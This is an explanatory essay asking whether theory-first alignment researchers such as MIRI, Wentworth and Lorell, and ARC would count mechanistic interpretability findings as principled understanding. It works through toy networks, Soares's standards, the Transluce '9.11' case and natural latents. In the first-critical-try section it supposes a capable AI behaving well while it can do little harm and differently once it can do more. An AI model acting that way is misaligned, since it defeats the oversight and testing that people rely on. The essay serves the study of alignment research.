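# Would theory-first alignment researchers accept interpretability findings as principled understanding?

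## The two research traditions and the question between them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. The training process they design adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell why it does just by looking at the numbers.

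Two groups of researchers focus on this ignorance. Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" from here on) researchers examine the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs. Theory-first researchers hold that alignment needs a general theory, either of minds or of explanation itself, and they judge empirical work by what it adds to such a theory. Both groups say they want understanding, though they seem to mean rather different things by it. No theory-first group has issued a verdict on whether interpretability provides the kind it wants, but these groups have published standards, and some have reacted to particular findings. Beyond that, we have to judge the findings against those standards ourselves.

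### Taking a network apart

Consider a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Between the inputs and the output sit two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The fixed numbers in these formulas, such as the −2, are the network's weights. (The added −1 is technically a bias, but the difference does not matter here.) Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, and they change with the input.

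| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1. It carries a feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, in this case that both inputs are on. The connections from the inputs through h₂ to the output form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step. The hypothesis is that this circuit subtracts 2 when both inputs are on. Researchers test such hypotheses by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. Holding h₂ at 0 makes the output wrong only in the bottom row, as the hypothesis predicts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers,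 describes the same procedure for real networks, which is to break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then check.

Looking inside can distinguish networks that no amount of testing on the four training cases could tell apart. For the inputs 2 and 0, which never came up in training, the formulas give h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0. Another network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and output h₁ + h₂, also gets all four training cases right, but it outputs 2 on these inputs. However, this second network has no "both" feature, so even a complete and correct account of the first would mislead anyone who applied it to the second.

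Real networks are also much harder to read, because their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a widely used explanation, the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent five features whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is on, measuring along all five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the right feature. This method breaks down when several features are on together, so it is useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few apply at any one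 time. The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of neurons, so adding neurons quickly makes room for many more features. To separate the overlapping features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction while penalizing the use of many directions at once. Each direction on the list is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

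### Who the theory-first researchers are

Much theory-first work belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs, reasoning and agency are in any agent, however it is built. Its problems include how a reasoner should treat mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. One question listed in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent, is close to interpretability.

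The method looks odd to outsiders because it involves almost no experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends this by comparing it with the theory of computation. Computation is the same whatever it runs on, and Alan Turing could work out its nature in 1936 without running experiments. Altair thinks agency is similar, and that the field lacks "understanding of the information we already have". Altair also thinks experiments on current models would not help, because those models do not yet display the phenomenon the field studies.

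A reader who replied at length found Altair's position hard to believe. The reader argued that humans are agents of a sort and current models are somewhat agentic and easy to query, so a theory of agency that yields no predictions about either gives little reason to trust it about superintelligence. The reader also suspected that computation was a lucky case, and that most intuitive notions never turn into neat mathematics. Another reader answered with cases where armchair reasoning had succeeded, such as Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The objection that such successes counted only once somebody had checked them seems right. But if Altair is correct about current models, even a perfect interpretability account of one would not be an account of the thing that matters. Altair is friendly towards interpretability researchers and says they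 can usefully experiment on existing models because they are asking different questions, but this does not mean that Altair accepts their answers as answers to Altair's own questions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is one of the three groups that matter most here. It did much to start agent foundations and published mathematical papers on it in the 2010s. Soares has also set out tests of what counts as understanding a mind. By 2025, MIRI was arguing in *The Problem* that the world should halt progress towards superintelligence because no adequate theory was anywhere near.

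John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural abstractions, roughly the summaries of the world that very different minds would all find useful. *The Plan* (2025) sets out their aim of clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction well enough "to do interpretability that works and generalizes robustly". They want the theory first, and they regard most current interpretability work as not particularly relevant to their question about how networks represent the world. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that between 1 and 10 people work full-time on the subject, while its *Reverse engineering* entry gives a figure of 100 to 200 for that field.

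The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the closest of the three to interpretability. Paul Christiano founded it and returned as executive director in 2026, with Jacob Hilton as vice-president of research. Its theory concerns explanation more than agents. ARC wants methods that automatically find explanations of neural networks good enough to support mechanistic estimates. These are predictions of a network's average behaviour deduced from its structure, not from running it on samples. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls the most ambitious interpretability research "quite similar to ARC's agenda", though less likely to succeed.

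Theory-first alignment researchers disagree widely, including about how likely catastrophe is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and gives a similar figure for AI takeover overall. A researcher who expects existing methods to hold up in most cases can treat a partial explanation as progress, but it is much less useful to one who thinks those methods will almost certainly fail. Whether theory-first researchers would accept interpretability findings as principled understanding therefore depends on the researcher.

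### The first critical try

Theory-first researchers are so demanding partly because of an argument near the top of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He argues that at some point somebody will use an AI that can cause irreversible catastrophe, and that if this first use goes wrong, nobody can correct the mistake and try again. He calls this the first critical try.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates the idea with a space probe. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. A valve had probably leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours, which collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but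 no test on the ground could have reproduced those eleven months exactly. Engineers also understood the probe far better than anyone understands a language model. A capable AI system, moreover, may be able to tell whether it is in a position to do harm. Its behaviour when it can do little harm may therefore be poor evidence of how it will behave when it can do more, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

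This makes it riskier to rely on understanding that holds only for systems already examined. In most engineering such knowledge is good enough, because if an account of last year's model turns out to be wrong about this year's, somebody notices and fixes it. On a first critical try, they have to fix it beforehand. Interpretability researchers can reply that they would dissect the new system too, before it can act. One participant in the comments on *Irretrievability* hopes for this, since catching a problem in time would turn a critical failure into a regular one. The hope is reasonable, but it requires the method, rather than the earlier explanation, to carry over to the new system, and all the evidence that the method works comes from weaker systems.

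Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before it". *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by Carlsmith, also treats these as separate claims. Yudkowsky now denies ever having held the stronger one and says the issue is whether people will learn enough. Put that way, much of the dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, which the story of a space probe cannot settle.

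The argument also gives theory only qualified support. MIRI concedes that a theory linking an AI's behaviour in training to its behaviour in deployment would face its real test only once, in the dangerous setting itself. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that mathematics could prove an AI safe. Theory improves the odds. The Mars Observer failed despite NASA's knowledge of physics, but it would have failed much earlier without that knowledge.

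### Natural history and principled understanding

The history of astronomy shows what kind of knowledge improves those odds. In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before him. His tables are natural history, meaning careful descriptions of particular specimens without general laws. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's records to show that Mars moves in an ellipse, and later found that for every known planet the square of the orbital period T is proportional to the cube of the average distance a from the Sun, or T² ∝ a³. Unlike a table, this law also covers planets outside the data, such as Uranus, which nobody had identified as a planet until 1781. But Kepler could not correctly explain what caused this pattern.

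Isaac Newton derived the pattern from laws of motion and gravity. For a planet much lighter than its star, T² = 4π²a³/GM, where M is the mass of the star and G is a constant of nature. The same formula works for moons around Jupiter once Jupiter's mass replaces the Sun's. Newton's mechanics also shows where Kepler's laws are slightly wrong, because it accounts for the planets' pull on one another. Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. This is principled understanding, meaning knowledge of why a system works that can also be used to predict how systems not yet examined will behave.

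The account of the little network with the "both" feature is closer to Brahe's work. Every number in it is correct, but it doesn't show that training might have produced the other network instead. A result like Kepler's might be that training on this task nearly always produces the same one of the two networks. With a theory like Newton's, researchers could derive which one from the task and the training process, and predict what change in the training would reverse the result.

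Kepler's place in the middle suggests that the difference is one of degree. Yudkowsky makes a less flattering comparison, likening AI developers in general, not interpretability researchers in particular, to nineteenth-century metallurgists. The metallurgists recorded which mixtures and temperatures gave good alloys, but they couldn't predict the crystal structures that made them good. Their knowledge was real and people built with it, but it helped least with alloys nobody had tried.

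Interpretability researchers aim to do more than catalogue observations. In their review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This standard is demanding, but it applies to one network at a time, so an account could meet it in full without explaining the next network. They also list predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the field's goals, and achieving that would bring the field closer to general laws like Newton's.

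The two sides disagree on four questions. The first is whether an explanation of one network holds for others with different training or a different design. The second is whether the explanation is complete, since it may cover only part of what a network does and miss the dangerous part. The third is whether anyone could have predicted what was inside the network before examining it. The fourth is whether an explanation will still hold in more capable systems. This is the hardest to test because those systems do not exist yet.

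## MIRI's standard of understanding

MIRI's researchers began asking what it would take to understand an AI years before anyone had a capable language model to examine. They imagined a much easier version of the problem, with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal, and looked for what they still could not do.

### Solving a problem in principle

Chess was MIRI's favourite illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. Part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move has to follow from the last.

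In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly. Score each finished game +1 if White has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if Black has won. Then work backwards, giving every earlier position p a value V(p):

V(p) = the highest value among the positions one move later, if White is to move

V(p) = the lowest value among the positions one move later, if Black is to move

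Suppose White can play move A, after which Black's replies lead to +1 or −1, or move B, after which every reply leads to 0. Black would choose the −1, so A is worth −1 and White should play B. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no real computer could finish this calculation for the full game of chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched only a small part of the tree of possible moves and estimated the rest. But its designers could not have begun without the idea of this tree, which Poe lacked.

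In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares applied this lesson to AI, arguing that if you cannot say how you would write a program even for a computer the size of Jupiter, you are probably missing some important concepts. His test case was a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew how, in principle, to get high scores from a sealed box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program can do this by treating every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discarding those that conflict with its observations, giving simpler ones more weight, and choosing the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It never has to examine how a hypothesis works, because the score is part of the hypothesis's output.

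Maximizing diamond is harder because the AI receives no score. It has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also has to keep counting the same thing after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to build a model that allowed this, even with unlimited computing power.

Interpretability researchers do something close to this when they search for features, since they are trying to locate concepts inside a model that nobody designed for inspection. A researcher who found a "diamond" feature would have partly answered the question of where the carbon atoms are. But the feature would also have to pick out diamond after the network had learned new physics, and finding it in one network at one time does not establish that it would.

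Soares also gave an example that makes a good case for looking inside individual systems. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design did without the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Its circuit tracks acted as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. More tests in the same room would have made the design look reliable, but anyone who knew how it worked could predict that it would fail without the computer. Soares concluded that people need to understand the search process that produces such designs. That is true, but understanding this one design was enough to predict its failure.

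### Removing confusion

MIRI called the progress it wanted "deconfusion". In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described this as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used infinity as an example. If 8 + ∞ = ∞, then subtracting ∞ from both sides seems to give 8 = 0, and the best mathematicians of 1700 could not explain the mistake. Georg Cantor later compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight items to the list 1, 2, 3, … does not change its size, because moving each item n to place n + 8 makes room for them. But subtraction has no fixed answer, since removing infinitely many items from an infinite list can leave none, eight or infinitely many. Once Cantor had worked this out, much less gifted people could learn it.

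Yudkowsky made a similar point in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world that is trying to reach the Moon without Newtonian mechanics. Engineers there want to point a rocket at the Moon and let the pilot steer. Beth, a researcher, is instead trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her critic objects that nobody plans to travel to the Moon by cannon, and she agrees.

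In our world her problem has a short answer. On an airless, perfectly round Earth with radius r and surface gravity g, a ball fired horizontally at speed v needs an acceleration of v²/r towards the centre to keep moving in a circle. Gravity supplies exactly this when v²/r = g, so

v = √(gr) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

This doesn't help with designing a fuel tank. But deriving it takes the same concepts as plotting a course to the Moon, so people who can't derive it almost certainly couldn't plot one. Beth wants mathematics to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. She also wants claims about how a design will behave to be precise enough that other people can show when they are wrong.

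Interpretability researchers can already make claims of this kind about small networks. For example, the hypothesis about the previous section's network, that h₂ subtracts 2 when both inputs are on, is precise enough to be proved wrong. However, MIRI also wanted precise concepts for things like goals and optimization, and Nate Soares admitted in 2018 that he did not have them. He thought, for instance, that Deep Blue was safe partly because it reasoned only about a chessboard and not about the real world. But he could not say exactly what reasoning about the real world was. It could not require a correct picture of physics, because ancient humans reasoned about the world without one. A complete list of a network's circuits will not settle whether the network has a goal if nobody can say what in it would count as one.

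Careful observation may still be the way to get such concepts. In Soares's telling, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism, guided by an intuition he could not formalize, and James Clerk Maxwell read them and reduced them to a few lines of mathematics. Interpretability researchers could reasonably see their work as similar to Faraday's, though Soares did not make that comparison, and MIRI was not waiting for someone to formalize their findings. It expected an AI built on principles like those of 2018 to be "too opaque to align in practice", so it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The alternative was supposed to be transparent from the start.

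Soares argued that people need this kind of theory to aim a powerful AI. He never claimed that they need it to build one, and evolution produced human minds without any such theory. How convincing his argument is depends largely on how far current methods are from being good enough. Somebody who thinks today's systems need only a few adjustments will see little point in studying idealized problems.

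### What a science of minds would look like

In 2023 Soares wrote that AI used to be a science, in the sense that researchers were trying to develop a theory of cognition, but that most had since given up on understanding minds and simply trained larger networks. He made an exception for interpretability researchers, whose work he thought could become part of the foundations of a future science.

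To show what that science might look like, Soares imagined that the world had stopped building more capable AI and that regulators had to decide who could safely continue. The regulators would need to distinguish researchers who understood AI systems from those who only said they did. He suggested that those who understood could write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained AI does and that nobody had known how to write before. They would also find strange failures and loopholes by reasoning, before anyone found them by trial and error. Ideally, several teams would have shown both abilities and would have competing models of how AI minds would work at larger scales.

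Writing a program is a hard test to fake, because a vague idea of what part of a network does is not enough to build a replacement. The small network from the previous section would not count, since people already knew how to write a program that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A bigger problem is that a hand-written program can do the same job in a different way. That section described two networks that gave identical answers on all four training cases, and someone who had built one could still be wrong about how the other worked. Writing such a program would therefore show that researchers understood the task, but not that they understood the network that had learned it. Some abilities may also depend on so many separate facts that nobody could write them all down, even if the underlying principle were clear. Soares partly allowed for this by asking only for small programs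 that do parts of the job.

Predicting failures tests knowledge of the network itself. In the little network, if the inputs sum to s and s is at least 1, then h₁ = s and h₂ = s − 1, so the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. Without running the network, we can predict that the inputs 3 and 0 will make it output −1, an answer it never gave in training. Soares wanted researchers to be able to make such predictions about language models, and in 2023 he thought they mostly, though not entirely, lacked this kind of knowledge.

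Soares counts competing theories as a sign of understanding. At most one of them can be completely right, but if the teams behind them had passed all the other tests, their theories would make different predictions about larger systems. Developers could then build a slightly larger system to see who was right. This is the only one of Soares's signs that directly concerns systems nobody has examined yet.

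Soares said that a civilization could perhaps survive the situation he imagined, but he did not think all this would make AI safe. He also expected that anyone who could see how a language model worked would find a horrifying mess of hacks and coincidences, and would learn how to make it more capable before learning how to point it in the right direction. This argument is about when it is safe to acquire understanding, and it gives no reason to think that interpretability researchers can't acquire it.

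### Three conditions for interpretability

Soares had addressed interpretability more directly in 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a survey of other researchers' plans. He judged each plan by whether it would survive what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. He wrote the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. The imaginary version of Neel Nanda, the head of interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks what would happen if the field got a lot of interpretability.

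Soares replied that this would be great, but that it would solve the central problem only if three things were true, and he was sceptical about all of them. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that had been through the sharp left turn. The AI's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim the AI at a concept of people's choosing. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding of this alien mind to do the aiming.

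He explained the worry about difficult concepts elsewhere in the survey, while discussing a different plan. In his analogy, someone scans the brains of our ancestors throughout their evolution and decodes the visual system of early mammals. The methods still work well on primates. Then the species invents language and abstract thought, and the tools for reading images are not much help in understanding someone's reasoning about topology, even though everything learned about vision might still be true.

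The condition about the AI's design is different because no amount of skill at interpretability can guarantee it. A researcher might explain a network perfectly and discover that nobody could aim it. That would be a scientific achievement, and arguably a very useful one, since it would be a good reason not to use the network. Soares's conditions are therefore stricter than a test of understanding, because they concern whether interpretability could solve alignment without help from any other plan.

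This helps explain how Soares could doubt all three and still "full-throatedly" endorse more work on interpretability. He expected it to be a "force-multiplier that awaits some other plan". At the end of the survey, he complained that most newcomers to alignment were doing research that seemed doomed, but he named interpretability as an exception. He also approved of a comment by his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, who thought the field's big bottleneck was understandability or interpretability. He criticized interpretability researchers for aiming too low. If some of them aimed for the ability to understand and rebuild the first artificial minds in the time available, he said he would count that as a real attempt on the problem, much as he already counted Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

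The real Nanda's view has since moved closer to the modest role that Soares predicted for interpretability. By 2025 he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely, and saw it as one useful tool among many.

### The Deep Blue comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to chess in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its pages, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, begins with "No". They point out that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. They compare interpretability researchers to biochemists who suspect that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease. They say all interpretability work combined has achieved "not even one-thousandth of that level of understanding", a figure they did not calculate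 but stand by. They also guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be.

Few interpretability researchers would dispute that neural networks are poorly understood. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and British authorities that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's hidden reasoning, Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Interpretability researchers and MIRI disagree more about what would count as understanding them.

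Deep Blue fits the standard well but not perfectly. According to a 2002 account by its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the part of the program that judged positions recognized about 8,000 patterns, each with a value that raised or lowered the position's score. The team devised most of the patterns and set most of the values by hand, but it also used automated methods to find patterns that seemed badly defined and to adjust some of the values for the king's safety. The engineers knew what each value was for, but sometimes their best reason for choosing it over a slightly different one was that it made the program's choices look more like a grandmaster's.

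Even perfect knowledge of the numbers would not explain why Deep Blue won. If you know that one of them is a bonus for putting a rook on an open file, you know something the program favours, but Kasparov favoured it too. To explain the victory, you also have to describe the search. Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and applied Shannon's rule to them, using its estimates where the search stopped. Rough estimates were good enough because a deep search finds many of the captures and checkmates that they would miss. In some artificial games, searching deeper makes play worse, so the explanation also depends on facts about chess. Most of it would still hold if somebody changed hundreds of the numbers.

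Understanding how a program works doesn't require knowing what each of its numbers means either. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than Deep Blue, has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020. Chess programmers understand how its search works, though nobody can say what each of the network's weights means. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee uses Stockfish as an example of something that will predictably win even though its moves are hard to predict.

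The natural reply is that people worry about what a powerful AI will try to achieve, not whether it will succeed. We know what a chess program is aiming for because its programmers wrote the rules of chess into it, but nobody wrote a goal into a language model. This seems right, and it makes looking inside more important for language models than for chess programs. But it also means that the most useful things to know about Deep Blue are its goal and its method, and working out what every number in it means would be a roundabout way to learn them.

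Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the parts of AI that people understand are at the wrong level of abstraction. A car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds, and explaining it in terms of quantum fields wouldn't help someone who asked how it works, even if the explanation were true. Similarly, someone who understood everything about weights, activations and training could still be baffled by what an AI did next.

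In Deep Blue, the individual numbers were also a useful level of explanation, because people had written the program in terms of chess. In a trained network, the two levels may differ. If features overlap across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, it may not be useful to ask what a single neuron means. An account of how a network forms plans could be accurate and useful while leaving millions of its weights unexplained, just as an engineer can understand a steam engine without tracking each molecule of steam. Such an account would fail the Deep Blue standard as the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement states it, but it might still give the authors most of what they want, and their argument about levels suggests that they should welcome it.

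### Why did the model think 9.11 was bigger?

The same page contains the clearest reaction on record from anyone at MIRI to a particular interpretability finding. In 2024 people online noticed that language models said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 and defended the answer when asked to explain it.

Transluce, an independent research lab run by friends and acquaintances of the book's authors, studied Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. For every position in the network where an activation could appear, Transluce collected statistics on which words and sentences produced the strongest activity. Others had tried this before, but Transluce also trained a second AI to summarize the results in English, so that a person could look up a position and read what usually activated it.

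In their demonstration, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was bigger, and it wrongly answered 9.11. They then read the summaries of the positions that had been most active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the strongest related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. This made sense of the mistake, because 11 September comes after 9 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

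Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration. He had never seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's thinking and remove it to fix a problem, though he allowed that others might have done so without his knowing. But he noted that fixing the mistake would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. He wrote that having a rough idea of what millions of positions are related to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means. He compared the result to climbing one foot up a thousand-foot mountain, and did not think it had brought anyone closer to explaining how language models talk like people.

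Both the applause and the reservation seem justified. The intervention was much better evidence than the English summaries alone would have been. If the date and verse activations had only happened to accompany the error, suppressing them would probably not have corrected it. But the intervention doesn't show exactly how they caused it. The model may have been treating the numbers as dates or verses, or it may have been comparing the digits after the point as the whole numbers 9 and 11, as people do with software versions, with the date activations adding just enough influence to produce the error.

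Asking the model to compare 9.9 with 9.87 could help separate these explanations, because no month has 87 days and no ninth chapter in the Bible has 87 verses. If confusion with dates and verses fully explains the error, the model should do much better on this comparison. If it is comparing 9 with 87, it should make the same mistake. Correctly predicting the result before running the test would be a small example of the foresight Soares asked for in 2023. The original demonstration was not an example of it, because Transluce explained the failure after the public had already found it.

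The demonstration also bears on the supplement's distinction between reading a mind and arranging it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that being able to see what an AI is thinking does not automatically let you change its thinking to suit you. Transluce's researchers did correct a model's answer to one question by suppressing a few activations, but they knew the right answer in advance, so they could tell at once whether the change had worked. This is only a beginning toward the kind of arranging that matters for alignment, which is giving an AI aims that it keeps in situations where nobody can check the answer.

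The authors still support interpretability research. They recall advising a major philanthropic foundation about ten years earlier to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way, and they say they would give the same advice today. They reasoned in part that a funder could judge good interpretability research more easily than MIRI's own work.

### Where MIRI's own research stands

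Yudkowsky's response to Transluce is now some years old, and interpretability methods have changed since. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes a way to turn a model's activations directly into text. This looks like a considerable advance in reading activations, but it is unclear whether Yudkowsky thinks it is much progress toward understanding. Neither he nor Soares seems to have commented publicly on it or on other interpretability findings from 2026.

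MIRI's own technical work has not met its standard either. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out MIRI's first agenda, which dealt with the mathematical problems of agent foundations. The employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". In his 2022 survey, Soares guessed that, at the previous decade's pace, research of the kind MIRI was supporting would take about a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

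Technical research stopped being MIRI's main focus around 2022 (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Research* page now describes the organization's aim as halting the development of increasingly general AI, and the first technical questions it lists are about how to make such a halt work. In August and September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* covered subjects such as how to verify what computing power is being used for. In a footnote to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote that, in their view, humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability.

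## The natural-abstractions standard of understanding

Soares's 2022 survey included an imagined conversation with John Wentworth, which portrayed him as spending most of his time trying to describe human values. Wentworth replied in the comments that he was mostly working on how abstractions end up represented in minds, and how those representations correspond to structures in the environment. He wanted claims about this that people could test on many existing systems, and theorems showing that the claims extend to new kinds of systems. He added that this looked like "a much more ambitious version of interpretability work".

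By this standard, an interpretability finding counts as understanding to the extent that it tests a general claim. If a theory had predicted that any network trained on enough chemistry would contain a diamond feature, finding one in a single language model would also be evidence about networks nobody has built yet. In another comment, Wentworth asked for tools that keep working when a network's design, training or internal concepts change, without much new effort each time. He also wanted the tools to connect what they find to something people understand, such as a search process or an object in the world.

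In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell defend putting theory first by arguing that engineering works well where people already have a solid theory, and that trial and error rarely gets far until theory has narrowed down what to try. Language models are an awkward case for this view, because developers made them capable largely by trial and error. But it is easy to check whether a model has become more capable, and much harder to check whether anyone has understood it.

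### Concepts that don't depend on the mind

The theory they have in mind starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the *Natural Abstraction* entry on the forum LessWrong, most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, so a short summary captures nearly all the details that do. The hypothesis is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

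Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless for predicting the gas. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay constant, and soon only they are useful. This would be true even for a superintelligence, because its measurements would also be imperfect. The reason to think in terms of temperature therefore comes from how the gas behaves and does not depend on who is observing it.

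This is much less obvious for the concepts that matter most in alignment. One reader of *The Plan* objected that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours, and that how our values would develop on reflection probably depends on our minds too. If so, an AI could share our concept of temperature without having any simple concept of what we care about.

### Natural latents

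Wentworth and Lorell's main mathematical result concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent between them if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

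Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, learning one half gives you no further information about the other. If 400 of the first 500 flips come up heads, you would expect about 400 heads in the other 500. But if you already knew the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the first half would not change your expectations. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly.

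Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either half alone. The bias satisfies this only approximately. If the bias is 0.8, an estimate from the 500 flips in either half has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018.

A natural latent must meet both conditions, so it contains everything the two halves have in common and nothing else. Whether the coin favours heads is usually clear from either half, but it does not mediate, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both favour heads and we should expect different proportions of heads from them. The list of the first 500 flips does mediate, but nobody could recover it from the other half.

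In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this definition to ask when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. In their setup, two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about everything else. They divide the observations in the same way, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but Alice does not know which latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

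In one direction of the proof, Alice can read her latent off either half, so it consists of information that the halves share. Bob's latent accounts for everything the halves share, so it must contain hers. In the other direction, Bob's latent must contain Alice's whichever latent he chooses. He could use X₁, since someone who already knows the first 500 flips can learn nothing more about them from the rest. Alice must therefore be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone too.

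Real concepts will meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem also has an approximate form:

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

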